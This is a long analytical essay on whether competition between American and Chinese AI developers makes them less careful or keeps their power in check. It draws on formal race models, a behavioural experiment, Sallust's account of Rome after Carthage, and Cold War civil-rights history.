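# Rivalry as a check on AI developers, and what follows when it ends

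## What is being asked, and who the rivals are

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Private companies do most of the building in both countries, and both governments regard the outcome as a matter of economic and military power. The competition comes up constantly in arguments about AI safety. In the usual example, a laboratory's safety staff ask for two more months to test a new model, and its managers hear that a foreign competitor will use that time to pass them. Does having a competitor make the laboratory behave better or worse, and what changes if the competitor drops out?

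Presidents and chief executives reason in much the same way. According to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026), Donald Trump cited China that September as a reason not to slow AI development. Dario Amodei, who heads the American developer Anthropic and had just called for a slower pace, said the United States could slow down only as far as China would not catch up. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described AI leaders as facing a choice between falling behind and losing control.

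Some writers doubt that a safety delay hurts a laboratory's competitive position as much as the managers fear. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that a slower pace may set the United States back little or not at all, partly because haste also causes delays: failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have each delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points to the large American advantage in computing power. If they are right, the laboratory's dilemma is milder than it looks. But managers act on what they believe about a competitor, and many believe the danger of falling behind is real.

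### The developers and their governments

A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds AI systems at or near the highest current level of capability. In the United States the leaders are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, identified the same three in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Meta and Amazon also train large models.

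The Chinese field is more crowded. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) lists Tencent, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu (also called Z.AI) and Alibaba as leading companies, and the phone maker Xiaomi has joined them. Several of these firms release "open-weight" models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Moonshot presented one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Franzen (2026) expected it to become the best open-weight model in the world. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that it was 93 days behind the best proprietary models in early December. That figure compares open models with closed ones, so it is only a rough guide to the gap between the two countries. Alibaba, for example, keeps its strongest model closed.

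Neither the US nor the Chinese government is a leading builder of AI systems. Washington mainly uses export controls against its rival. Three successive administrations have restricted sales of advanced chips, and of the machines that make them, to Chinese firms. Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors, and its armed forces buy commercial models, including DeepSeek's. This account of both governments comes from Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026). Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories and wants tighter controls on them, so the paper's judgements about Chinese motives need more caution than its list of measures. Both governments could also regulate AI. Chinese officials have announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI systems, Thorbecke reports, and a policy document that Beijing issued in September 2026 lists loss of control among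 the risks.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, observes in her chapter of the 2025 collection that commercial developers often have different timelines and incentives from their governments. A statement such as "China will not slow down" therefore leaves unclear who would have to slow down.

### Three rivalries in one

"The AI race" can refer to at least three contests, each between different rivals. American companies compete with one another for customers, staff and investment. The United States competes with China. Many American writers also describe a struggle between democratic and authoritarian blocs. In *AI 2027*, a much-discussed fictional forecast, the leading American company fights "twin arms races", one against China and one against competitors at home.

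The gaps between companies can be very small. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the group behind that forecast, the AI Futures Project, notes that several American companies were competing for first place at the start of 2026, and it imagines two competitors only one month behind the leader. If that is roughly right, a San Francisco laboratory that cuts its testing short may have more to fear from a company across town than from one in Beijing, whatever reason its managers give. Domestic and foreign rivalry call for different remedies. Congress could impose the same testing period on every American company, and none of them would lose ground to another by complying.

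No such authority stands above the United States and China. Either government can promise restraint, and the other must decide whether to believe it. Kreps notes that it is hard to check whether such a promise is being kept, because code can be copied or hidden in ways that missiles cannot. The rivalry may also damage the institutions that could check. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that US-China competition has already slowed work on an international framework for safe AI.

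Anthropic writes of a lead for "democracies". The plural is accurate for computer chips, since the most advanced ones depend on firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as well as the United States. An American lead therefore depends partly on allies whose interests may differ from Washington's. Chinese commentators tend to see a simpler contest between the United States and China. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites Chinese experts who regard both sides of the American debate about slowing AI development as attempts to contain China.

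Amodei's proposal shows why it helps to distinguish between the contests. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for pacing, which means deliberately slowing, but not stopping, the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. The plan has three steps. First, a company gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. A single company can do this alone, and Anthropic has committed to doing it. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Parts of this are legally difficult and would need government support. Third, democratic countries coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent that anyone can verify compliance. Each step involves a wider circle of competitors, and success at one step does not resolve the contest at the next.

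External rivalry here means lasting competition with a capable foreign opponent, mainly the competition between the United States and China. It does not include the competition between OpenAI and Anthropic, which would continue if the external rivalry ended.

### Carelessness and abuse of power

A check is anything that deters some bad conduct by making those responsible worse off. Two kinds of bad conduct matter here, and a check on one may not deter the other.

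A careless developer intends no harm but takes too few precautions against accidents, misuse by others, or loss of control over an AI system. Abuse of power means deliberately using AI to dominate other people, firms or states. Authoritarian rulers have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish the rest, and Anthropic's paper raises the possibility that capable AI could do that work instead. A system built for this purpose might pass every safety test and do exactly what its owners intended.

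Rivalry could make carelessness worse. Brundage found that the time companies gave outside testers before releasing a model had shrunk within about two years, from many months in some cases to days or weeks. He attributes part of the change to better testing methods and part to tighter competition.

A more ordinary commercial example suggests that the same pressure could limit power. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue, at a fraction of the cost. A software firm that depends on an American supplier can then switch to another model if the supplier raises its prices or tries to dictate terms. The domination is mild here and so is the protection, which would not help a dissident against a police force, but the example shows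 how a weaker party gains from having an alternative. Open weights also have a drawback, since, as Anthropic points out, anyone who downloads such a model can strip out its safeguards.

So the question about the laboratory has two answers, which may conflict. If its foreign competitor dropped out, the laboratory might take its two months of testing, but fewer people might be able to refuse it anything. The categories sometimes overlap, since a government that rushes an untested system into use against an opponent is both careless and domineering.

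War between the rivals is another danger, studied in a separate literature. Kreps thinks a fast and fairly open race could reduce this danger, because states miscalculate when they are uncertain what the other side can do. Brundage fears that a government might strike first if it believed an opponent was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. Their disagreement is about stability between states, and resolving it would not show how a developer treats its own safety rules or the people subject to its power.

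### How the rivalry could end

Consolidation is the end of effective rivalry, leaving one developer, state or bloc that no other can match. It requires more than a lead, which is how far ahead one developer or country is of the next, usually measured in months. A country that is a year ahead still has a rival if the other side can catch up, or do serious harm while behind.

One way to get there is a technical victory. A developer might use AI to speed up its own research so much that nobody could close the gap. It is hard to say when this would have happened, because the contest has no agreed end point. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, objects to the race metaphor for this reason. It adds that competitors copy and reverse-engineer the leader's work, so racing ahead can speed them up too. Anthropic wants an American lead but also rejects the idea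 of a finish line. Even a decisive technical win might be incomplete in other respects. James Fearon, another contributor to the 2025 collection, argues that a state with an enormous AI advantage still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed opponent.

Projects within one country could also merge, or a government could nationalise them. That would end competition among the country's companies but might intensify competition with foreign developers, since a single national project would have the chips and staff of all the projects it replaced. Full consolidation would follow only if no foreign developer could match the national project.

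Rivals could instead agree to stop competing. LawAI, a legal research institute, has published a proposal for a joint US-Chinese laboratory. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt a version of it to each country's political context and values. The two governments would also split the computing power for running AI roughly equally, because even an excellent model is of little use to a state that can run only a few copies of it. The aim is to prevent either country from dominating the other, though together they would form a single bloc in relation to everyone else.

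Finally, a rival may drop out, even if the survivor has done nothing remarkable. It could run short of money or chips, suffer a political crisis, or decide that the effort is not worthwhile. According to Anthropic, Chinese executives already name scarce computing power as a chief constraint, so a forced exit is at least conceivable.

These routes to consolidation would leave different institutions and counterweights in place, so we can predict little about how the winner would behave without knowing which route it took.

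### Why the evidence is indirect

No AI rivalry of this kind has ended, so nobody can compare how American developers behave before and after losing their Chinese competitors. The argument has to rest on four substitutes for that comparison.

Mathematical models of races, in which competitors trade precaution against the chance of finishing first, make the logic explicit, but their results depend heavily on the modeller's assumptions. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft paper, cites a long-standing literature that links competition to greater risk-taking, which gives those assumptions some support from outside AI. In experiments on groups, researchers can switch a threat on and off, but the participants are volunteers and the stakes are small. The present conduct of companies and governments concerns the right actors, but the rivalry is always there, so when a safety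 practice slips, it is hard to separate the effects of competition, commercial pressure and inexperience, as Brundage's own caveat about testing times shows.

There are historical cases of rivalries ending, most notably the collapse of the Soviet Union. The comparison with AI is limited, because the United States did not gain a technology that might replace soldiers, police and researchers when it lost its main opponent in 1991. Public statements also need to be read with care, because a chief executive who says he would slow down if others did has not yet given anything up by saying so.

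### The positions

The first camp holds that rivalry makes developers careless, because anyone who takes precautions risks losing to someone who does not. A second holds that a capable rival restrains the powerful, either because it can resist them or, in an argument from Lawfare, because two nearly equal sides each fear permanent domination by the other and so become less willing to race. A third, which includes Anthropic, holds that democracies should first secure a clear lead, which would relieve the pressure to cut corners and strengthen their position in negotiating with China about safety.

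Sceptics reply that domestic politics (laws, elections, public opinion, a ruling party's own interests) shapes the conduct of developers and governments more than any foreign rival does. Thorbecke's account of China gives this some support, because a leadership preoccupied with control has little reason to tolerate machines that might threaten the party's grip, whatever the Americans do. In the United States, according to the Lawfare article, advertisements for a moratorium on state AI laws warned against letting China get the upper hand, although the opponents they were meant to defeat were American legislators.

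## The case that rivalry makes developers less careful

When a careful developer loses to a careless one, its precautions don't make the world safer, because the careless developer builds the first powerful AI. A developer that foresees this has a reason to cut corners before its competitor does.

Faster development also leaves less time to learn about safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, explain this with a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) Each developer has a safety range, the highest level of capability it can handle safely, and a capability frontier, the highest level it has reached. Development is safe while the frontier stays within the range. When the frontier is about to exceed the range, the developer has to hold back, and a race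 makes that harder. Racing also slows the growth of the range. If capabilities advance twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. They will therefore know less when each level of capability arrives, unless the race also brings in enough extra safety research to make up for the lost time.

### How a close competitor forces the leader's hand

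*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) is the best-known formal version of the argument. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, and its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

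A team values its own safe success at 1, another team's safe success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here e is the team's "enmity" towards the others. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers another team's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all developers know one another's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap D. The leader wants to be as careful as possible without losing, so we need to know when the runner-up would try to overtake it.

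1. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by going just below s − D, since it has to make up for its lower capability.
2. If it does so, its AI works safely with a probability of about s − D, and that is also its expected payoff.
3. If it holds back, the leader wins and succeeds with probability s. The runner-up values that success at 1 − e, so it expects s(1 − e).
4. It therefore holds back as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

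The leader gains nothing by taking more risk than it needs to win, so it chooses a safety level of D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1.

If enmity is 0.8 and the gap is 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster. If it chose 0.5 instead, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.3. Winning that way would be worth about 0.3 to the runner-up, compared with 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1 for holding back, so it would overtake. When the leader chooses 0.25, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to 0.05. That would be worth about 0.05, the same as holding back (0.25 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.05), so the runner-up no longer gains by overtaking.

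With the same enmity, a gap of 0.6 allows a safety level of 0.75, and a gap of 0.8 or more allows complete precautions. Lower enmity also helps. At an enmity of 0.4, a gap of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.5. With no rival, a team's expected payoff equals its safety level, s, so it does best by choosing 1.

This calculation depends on the runner-up's enmity. A leader may have to take risks even if it has no particular hostility towards its competitor, because it knows how much the competitor would hate to lose. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams could reach this point gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the other's last cut.

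### More teams and more information

The result also depends on how many teams there are and what they know. In the model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and an upper limit. When the limit is high, capability mostly decides the race and cutting corners gains little. The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with a limit of 1 and an enmity of 0.8.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
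|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 38% | 75% |
| Only its own capability | 63% | 80% |
| Everyone's capability | 59% | 79% |

Adding teams makes matters worse in every row. When all teams know each other's capability, this is because the top two are usually closer together in a larger field. The average gap between them is a third of the capability range with two teams and a sixth with five. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because then only weak teams gamble, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

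More surprisingly, teams in the model are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A leader that discovers a close competitor learns that it must give up most of its precautions to stay ahead. By this reasoning, publishing accurate comparisons of American and Chinese AI systems could make both sides less careful. But each team in the model chooses its safety level only once, so it cannot use what it learns to reward restraint or to respond when another team breaks a promise.

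### Why firms may race against their own interests

In the 2013 model, the only drawback of safety for a team is falling behind in the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In this model, when more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more of them into speed, and the resulting AI is more likely to be disastrous. Above a certain market size, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

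Dziuda argues in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a profit-seeking firm may as well compete and hope to win, since a catastrophe would hit it whether or not it took part. This could help explain why some executives invest billions in a technology they warn could be catastrophic. Bueno de Mesquita adds that such executives may sincerely want regulation, since a rule that binds everyone relieves each firm of the pressure to keep up.

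Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives illustrative numbers for this pressure. Three laboratories race from AI that can automate software engineering for machine learning to AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Gan takes both figures as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so they are not evidence of how dangerous a real race would be. If a common rule instead set the pace that was best for the three laboratories jointly, the same progress would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 6%. The risk is 53% with two laboratories racing and 81% with four.

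The laboratories go so fast because arriving early improves their chance of winning a commercial prize, and because each bears only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. If arriving early no longer helped to win the prize, the risk would fall to 12%. If each laboratory still competed for the prize but counted all the danger from its own research, the risk would be 33%. The relative importance of the two causes depends on the assumed danger. When Gan starts from a 25% risk, competition for the prize accounts for less than half of the difference between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two orders in which one can remove the causes.

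These results suggest that one responsible laboratory probably could not fix the problem alone. If one of the three slows to the jointly best pace, the others cut the share of their computing power devoted to capability research only from 50% to 35%, and the risk is still 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more optimistic about commitments. In their model, if a firm can convince its competitors that it will move cautiously, they should slow down too. Gan finds that competitors' response depends on the size of the prize, and that they may speed up slightly if the prize is small compared with what every laboratory stands to lose.

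Requiring more safety work has a similar weakness. In Gan's model, raising every laboratory's safety spending from 5% to 25% of its computing power lowers the risk only from 75% to 54%, partly because the laboratories respond by racing harder. With the same spending and a common limit on speed, the risk is about 4%.

### When competitors can slow down together

In some of these models, firms can avoid a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change their speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its competitor's.

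If both firms slow to the pace of safety, each gives up (1 − g)(α − β) in profit growth, because its competitor's slowdown offsets part of its loss. A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α. The outcome depends on how the danger of racing, measured as a rate, compares with these two amounts. If the danger is below the lower amount, the firms cannot sustain a joint slowdown. If it is above the higher amount, all-out racing by both firms cannot sustain itself, because a firm in the lead would gain by slowing down for a while even if its competitor never did. If it is between the two, either all-out racing or a joint slowdown can sustain itself.

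In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. The danger is 0.9, which falls between them. Two firms that start level and keep pace with safety each earn 0.4 for every unit of initial profit. If they race, each earns about 0.345. Both would prefer to go slowly, but a leader that slows down for a while against a competitor that never does earns only 0.340. The leader therefore races, and so does its competitor. Whether the firms race or go slowly depends only on what each expects the other to do.

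Fudenberg and Koh wrote about firms, though they think their results may also apply to the United States and China. If so, one government's mistaken belief that the other is racing could be enough to start a race that neither wanted. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence and warn the United States against provoking it into doing so.

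Secrecy makes a joint slowdown harder to sustain. AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so a competitor may learn of a breakthrough only after a delay. If the delay is six months and safety advances at half the firms' top speed, a firm that secretly races gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before the other can respond. In the middle range of danger, where firms may either race or pace, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in outside evaluators who work inside a company and report on its unreleased models.

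This result is compatible with the 2013 finding that information adds to the danger, because the two concern different uses of information. In the earlier model, a team learns how strong its competitors are and works out how much risk it must take to win. In the later one, a firm learns whether its competitor has departed from the agreed pace, and the competitor knows that the firm will respond. Transparency is therefore most useful where the parties are already exercising some restraint. Between two governments that have agreed on nothing, better information about each other's progress could still increase the danger, as Armstrong and his co-authors feared.

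The later model also complicates the case against rivalry. In one version, each firm keeps to the slower pace because it knows that if it sped up, the other would too. A capable competitor tempts a firm to rush, but its ability to retaliate can also help hold both firms back.

### Whether greater danger leads to restraint

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that fear of the technology would not make competitors slow down. In the paper's model, two players decide when to deploy a dangerous AI, and a catastrophe would harm both of them equally. The harm therefore cancels out when a player compares going first with going second. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which rational players deploy even though they expect to be worse off for it, and finds that this region grows as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

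Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, are more hopeful. They consider two states that can either pause work on superintelligence or race, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In their model, losing control of the AI can be much worse than losing the race, whereas in the 2013 model a disaster was at worst as bad as total defeat by another team. If a safe victory is worth 1 and losing control is worth −10, even a state that was certain to win the race would have an expected payoff of (0.85 × 1) − (0.15 × 10) = −0.65.

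The two states face one of four situations, depending on how far one leads the other and how much harm losing control would do. If the harm would be great enough, each pauses out of self-interest, whatever the other does. If it would be small and the states are nearly level, both race. In between, both may prefer a joint pause but fear pausing alone. In the fourth situation, the leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake while the leader is being careful. A smaller advantage from winning makes a stable pause easier to achieve, as does some uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

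The two papers differ on whether holding back makes anyone safer. If somebody will deploy the dangerous system anyway, a state that holds back only changes who causes the disaster, and Tan's conclusion is hard to avoid. If a state's pause removes much of the danger, or leads the other side to pause, then greater danger can be a reason to hold back. For the United States and China, this depends heavily on whether each can check what the other is doing, which Kreps thought harder for code than for missiles. It also depends on how dangerous their leaders think the technology is. Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements and opinion polls as signs of growing concern, but these are weak evidence of what the two governments believe.

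### What people did in an experimental race

All of these models assume that competitors calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually behave. They recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, and 340 finished. Most of the others failed to complete an earlier stage, ran out of time or lost their partner. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

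The researchers paired the participants and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, far more than anyone could expect to earn from the rounds, and players who tied split the prize.

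Depending on the group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round faced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback that wiped out their earnings from the race. The risk was proportional to the share of Unsafe choices, so a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30% chance. Players could see the accumulated risk, both sides' progress and their opponent's last move.

The two main predictions failed. Fernández Domingos and Han had expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found practically no difference. Nor did a player's general willingness to take risks, which they measured with a separate gambling task, predict Unsafe choices. They added the 10% group later, after seeing that players were not behaving as their original model implied. Players in that group took more risks than those in the other two. (One figure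 caption gives the opposite direction, but the regression estimates and the discussion agree on this one.)

The results about competition come from analyses the researchers had not planned. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In the main analysis, an opponent's Unsafe move multiplied the odds by 1.8 to 2.4, depending on what else the researchers took into account. In a second analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds rose by only about a third, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

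The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result barely reached statistical significance, and only when the analysis also included the player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again.

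A more basic problem is that every participant had an opponent, so the experiment cannot show whether competition made people less careful than they would have been alone. Unsafe also paid more in every round, whatever the opponent did, so players had a reason to choose it even if they didn't care about the race. And the setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI catastrophe could harm everyone. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge these last two features of their design and note that real competitors also have to consider regulation and their reputations. Their results fit the idea that risk-taking spreads from one competitor to another, but we can learn little from them about how a government, or a company with lawyers and a safety team, would respond to the same pressure.

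### Why losing a rival might not bring full precaution

In the simplest race model, a developer with no rival chooses complete safety. This is because the model assumes that the only downside of precautions is a lower chance of winning, so a team with nobody to beat has no reason to skip any. A real developer without rivals would still have to pay salaries and earn a return for investors, which could give it a reason to skip some precautions.

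The common rule in Gan's calculation removes every advantage of beating another laboratory, yet a 6% risk of catastrophe remains, because the three laboratories, acting as one, still prefer earlier profits and do not count the losses that a disaster would impose on everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh likewise count only the firms' own lost profits, and note that firms which cared about wider losses would find it easier to slow down. A single developer with no competitor might be much more careful than three racing ones, but it would be protecting its owners' interests. It would also have to know how dangerous its system was and stay alert to the danger, and without a competitor to fear, it might become complacent.

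The end of foreign rivalry would also leave domestic competitors in place. Gan's three laboratories are all in one country, and they race at a 75% risk even though the model has no foreign competitor. The 2013 formula gives a similar result if enmities can differ. Suppose a foreign and a domestic competitor both trail the leader by 0.2, and the foreign one has an enmity of 0.8 and the domestic one 0.4. With both in the race, the leader's safety level is only 0.25. If the foreign competitor drops out, the level rises to 0.5, but the domestic competitor still keeps the risk of disaster at 50%.

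None of these models covers what a winner would do with an AI that worked as intended. In the 2013 model, a safe success is worth 1 to the winner whether the winner uses the AI to cure diseases or to subjugate everyone else. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state with a decisive advantage could replace today's world of independent states with a hierarchy it controls. This would count as a success in a race model, provided the state kept control of its AI.

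However, fear of such domination can make a race more dangerous. A competitor might have high enmity because it expects the winner to dominate it. The same fear appears in the moratorium model as a large advantage from winning, which makes a stable pause harder to reach. If the competitors could credibly limit what a winner could do to the losers, each would have less reason to take risks to avoid losing.

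## The case that a rival keeps power in check

Race models end when somebody wins, but the case for keeping a rival concerns what happens afterward, when the winner has nobody left to fear. The argument is more than two thousand years old, and its most famous example is the Roman Republic after it destroyed Carthage.

### Rome after Carthage

Rome and Carthage, a trading power in what is now Tunisia, fought three wars over 118 years. According to later accounts, two senators disagreed before the third war about whether to destroy Carthage. Cato the Elder held up a fresh fig that he said came from there, only three days away by sea, and warned that such a close enemy would always be a mortal threat. Scipio Nasica wanted to spare the city. In the biographer Plutarch's version, written about 250 years later, Nasica thought that prosperity had made the Roman people reckless and that fear of Carthage,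 which was too weak to conquer Rome but too strong to ignore, would restrain them. Cato prevailed, and the Romans destroyed the city in 146 BC. Nasica may never have made this argument. Rehman (2021), in *Metus Hostilis*, thinks later writers probably attributed it to him with hindsight.

Sallust, a historian and former senator of the first century BC, made the idea famous. He wrote that the Roman Senate and people governed together with moderation until Carthage fell, because "fear of the enemy" (*metus hostilis*) kept the state's morals sound.

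Paleo‐Paz (2023), in *'Where Civil Blood Makes Civil Hands Unclean'*, explains that Sallust saw the Roman republic as divided between nobles who wanted to dominate and a people who wanted to be free of domination. He thought a dangerous enemy suspended this conflict by directing both sides' energies outwards. No law or institution had settled it, and when the enemy disappeared the two sides turned on each other.

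Victory also brought plunder and leisure. Sallust describes a craving for money, followed by a craving for power. Rome's citizens paid close attention to foreign affairs while the city was fighting for survival. Afterwards they lost interest, and a few men took control of the treasury, the provinces and the public offices.

Sallust's main example is Jugurtha, a Numidian prince who had one heir to the throne murdered and then attacked the other, Adherbal, whom Rome had promised to protect. Jugurtha's envoys bribed many senators, and Rome did not go to war until he had tortured Adherbal to death.

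### Problems with the Roman example

Sallust changed his account of when Rome's decline began. In his first book, Paleo-Paz notes, it starts in earnest only when the general Sulla returns from the East, some sixty years after Carthage fell. In his second, discord begins as soon as Carthage falls. In his last, the nobles and the people have been at odds since the early republic, when ordinary Romans repeatedly withdrew from the city in protest and won the right to elect their own officials, the tribunes. Sallust kept his theory by attributing an earlier period of harmony to fear of an earlier enemy, the Etruscans. This makes the theory hard to refute, because Rome was so often at war that a historian can find a frightening enemy for almost any period of peace at home.

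Roman historians also wrote partly to give readers moral examples to imitate or avoid, and a story of virtue ruined by success suited that purpose. The modern historian Ronald Syme thought that Sallust's constant contrast between Senate and people owed more to literary art than to history. Later scholars, especially Peter Brunt and Fergus Millar, argued that the people and their grievances did matter in Roman politics. Their work makes the conflict more credible, but it does not show that fear of Carthage had restrained it.

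Rome also gained a great deal of wealth and territory as it lost its rival, and the money might have corrupted its politics even if Carthage had survived. Some internal restraint remained, too. In Sallust's own account, a tribune stirred up public anger over the bribes, and fear of the people finally pushed the Senate into acting against Jugurtha.

Later thinkers also found the idea persuasive. Augustine praised Nasica for seeing that fear could teach citizens as it teaches children, and Machiavelli drew on Sallust too. The political theorist Neal Wood called the idea "Sallust's theorem", and Ioannis Evrigenis traced it through Machiavelli and Hobbes to modern political thought in *Fear of Enemies and Collective Action* (2008). Rehman applies it to the United States, whose foreign policy he thinks lost direction after the Cold War. He suggested in 2021 that competition with China was already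 helping Democrats and Republicans agree on industrial policy and infrastructure. He also warned that this competition could encourage xenophobia and lead officials to see every regional crisis as a test of strength with China.

This argument implies that a state which needs an enemy would be harmed by defeating it. Kapust (2011), in *Channeling Conflict through Antagonistic Rhetoric in the War with Catiline*, observes that Rome's decline seems inevitable if its public spirit depended on fear, though he thinks Sallust also saw some conflict as healthy. Fields (2008), in *Sallust, Jugurtha, and the Metus Hostilis*, reads Sallust as suggesting that Romans could restore harmony without such fear by pursuing virtue instead of wealth and office. He does not explain what would make them do so.

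Even if an outside threat unites people, their unity may not restrain their leader, because they may unite behind one who abuses power. A ruler who needs citizens to fight may have to treat them better, but only while the ruler needs their labour. A rival can restrain the powerful more directly by offering people an alternative, publicising misconduct, or threatening to stop a bid for dominance.

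### Somewhere else to turn

When two powers compete for the same customers or allies, each has to consider that it might lose them. A software firm that can replace an expensive American model with a Chinese one has this protection. Adherbal lacked it because, when Rome failed to defend him, no comparable power remained in North Africa for him to appeal to.

A recent example comes from *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer*, an article by the African Futures and Innovation programme at the Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation. According to the article, the US government blocked exports of Mythos, an Anthropic model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit software flaws, then lifted the block because it feared losing its narrow lead to China. Foreign users therefore regained access to a powerful American system partly because the United States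 had a competitor.

The episode also shows that rivalry can check power and weaken a precaution at the same time. Competition limited Washington's ability to decide alone who could use an important technology, but Washington had imposed the block because it feared what the model could do to computer systems around the world.

An alternative supplier does not help a dissident facing the police. Even a small state that switches suppliers may only become dependent on the new one, especially if it has to run the new system on that supplier's computers.

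### A rival with an audience

In the early 1950s, many American states required Black and white children to attend separate schools. The Soviet Union, seeking influence in Africa and Asia as European colonies there became independent, used American racism to argue against the United States. In *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Justice Department filed a brief asking the Supreme Court to view school segregation in the context of a world struggle between freedom and tyranny. Inkstick's *Foreign Policy Lessons from Brown v. Board of Education* quotes the brief's warning that discrimination "furnishes grist for the Communist propaganda mills". The department added that even friendly countries were beginning to doubt America's commitment to democracy. In 1954 the Court ruled against segregated schools.

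The legal historian Mary Dudziak argues in *Desegregation as a Cold War Imperative* and *Brown as a Cold War Case* (2004) that concern about America's reputation abroad helps explain why the federal government supported the plaintiffs in *Brown*. Soviet propaganda made segregation a diplomatic liability, which gave American campaigners a new argument whether or not the Soviet Union cared about Black Americans. In a passage quoted by Dickinson College's *Brown v. Board of Education (1954)*, Dudziak explains that the NAACP, the civil rights organisation behind the case, gained leverage by showing that its victories improved the country's standing.

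The evidence that concern about foreign relations influenced the Justice Department is stronger than the evidence that it influenced the Court. SuperSummary's *Cold War Civil Rights*, a study guide to Dudziak's book of the same name, quotes her acknowledging that there is no direct evidence that the justices discussed segregation's effect on foreign relations. Her circumstantial evidence is that Justice William O. Douglas had written about how people in India and Pakistan saw American racism, and that several of his colleagues had also travelled widely.

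Foreign criticism gives a government a reason to improve what foreigners can see, which may be much less than what the people it mistreats need. A ruling against school segregation helped America's image abroad whether or not black and white children then attended school together, and the State Department quickly used the ruling in its propaganda.

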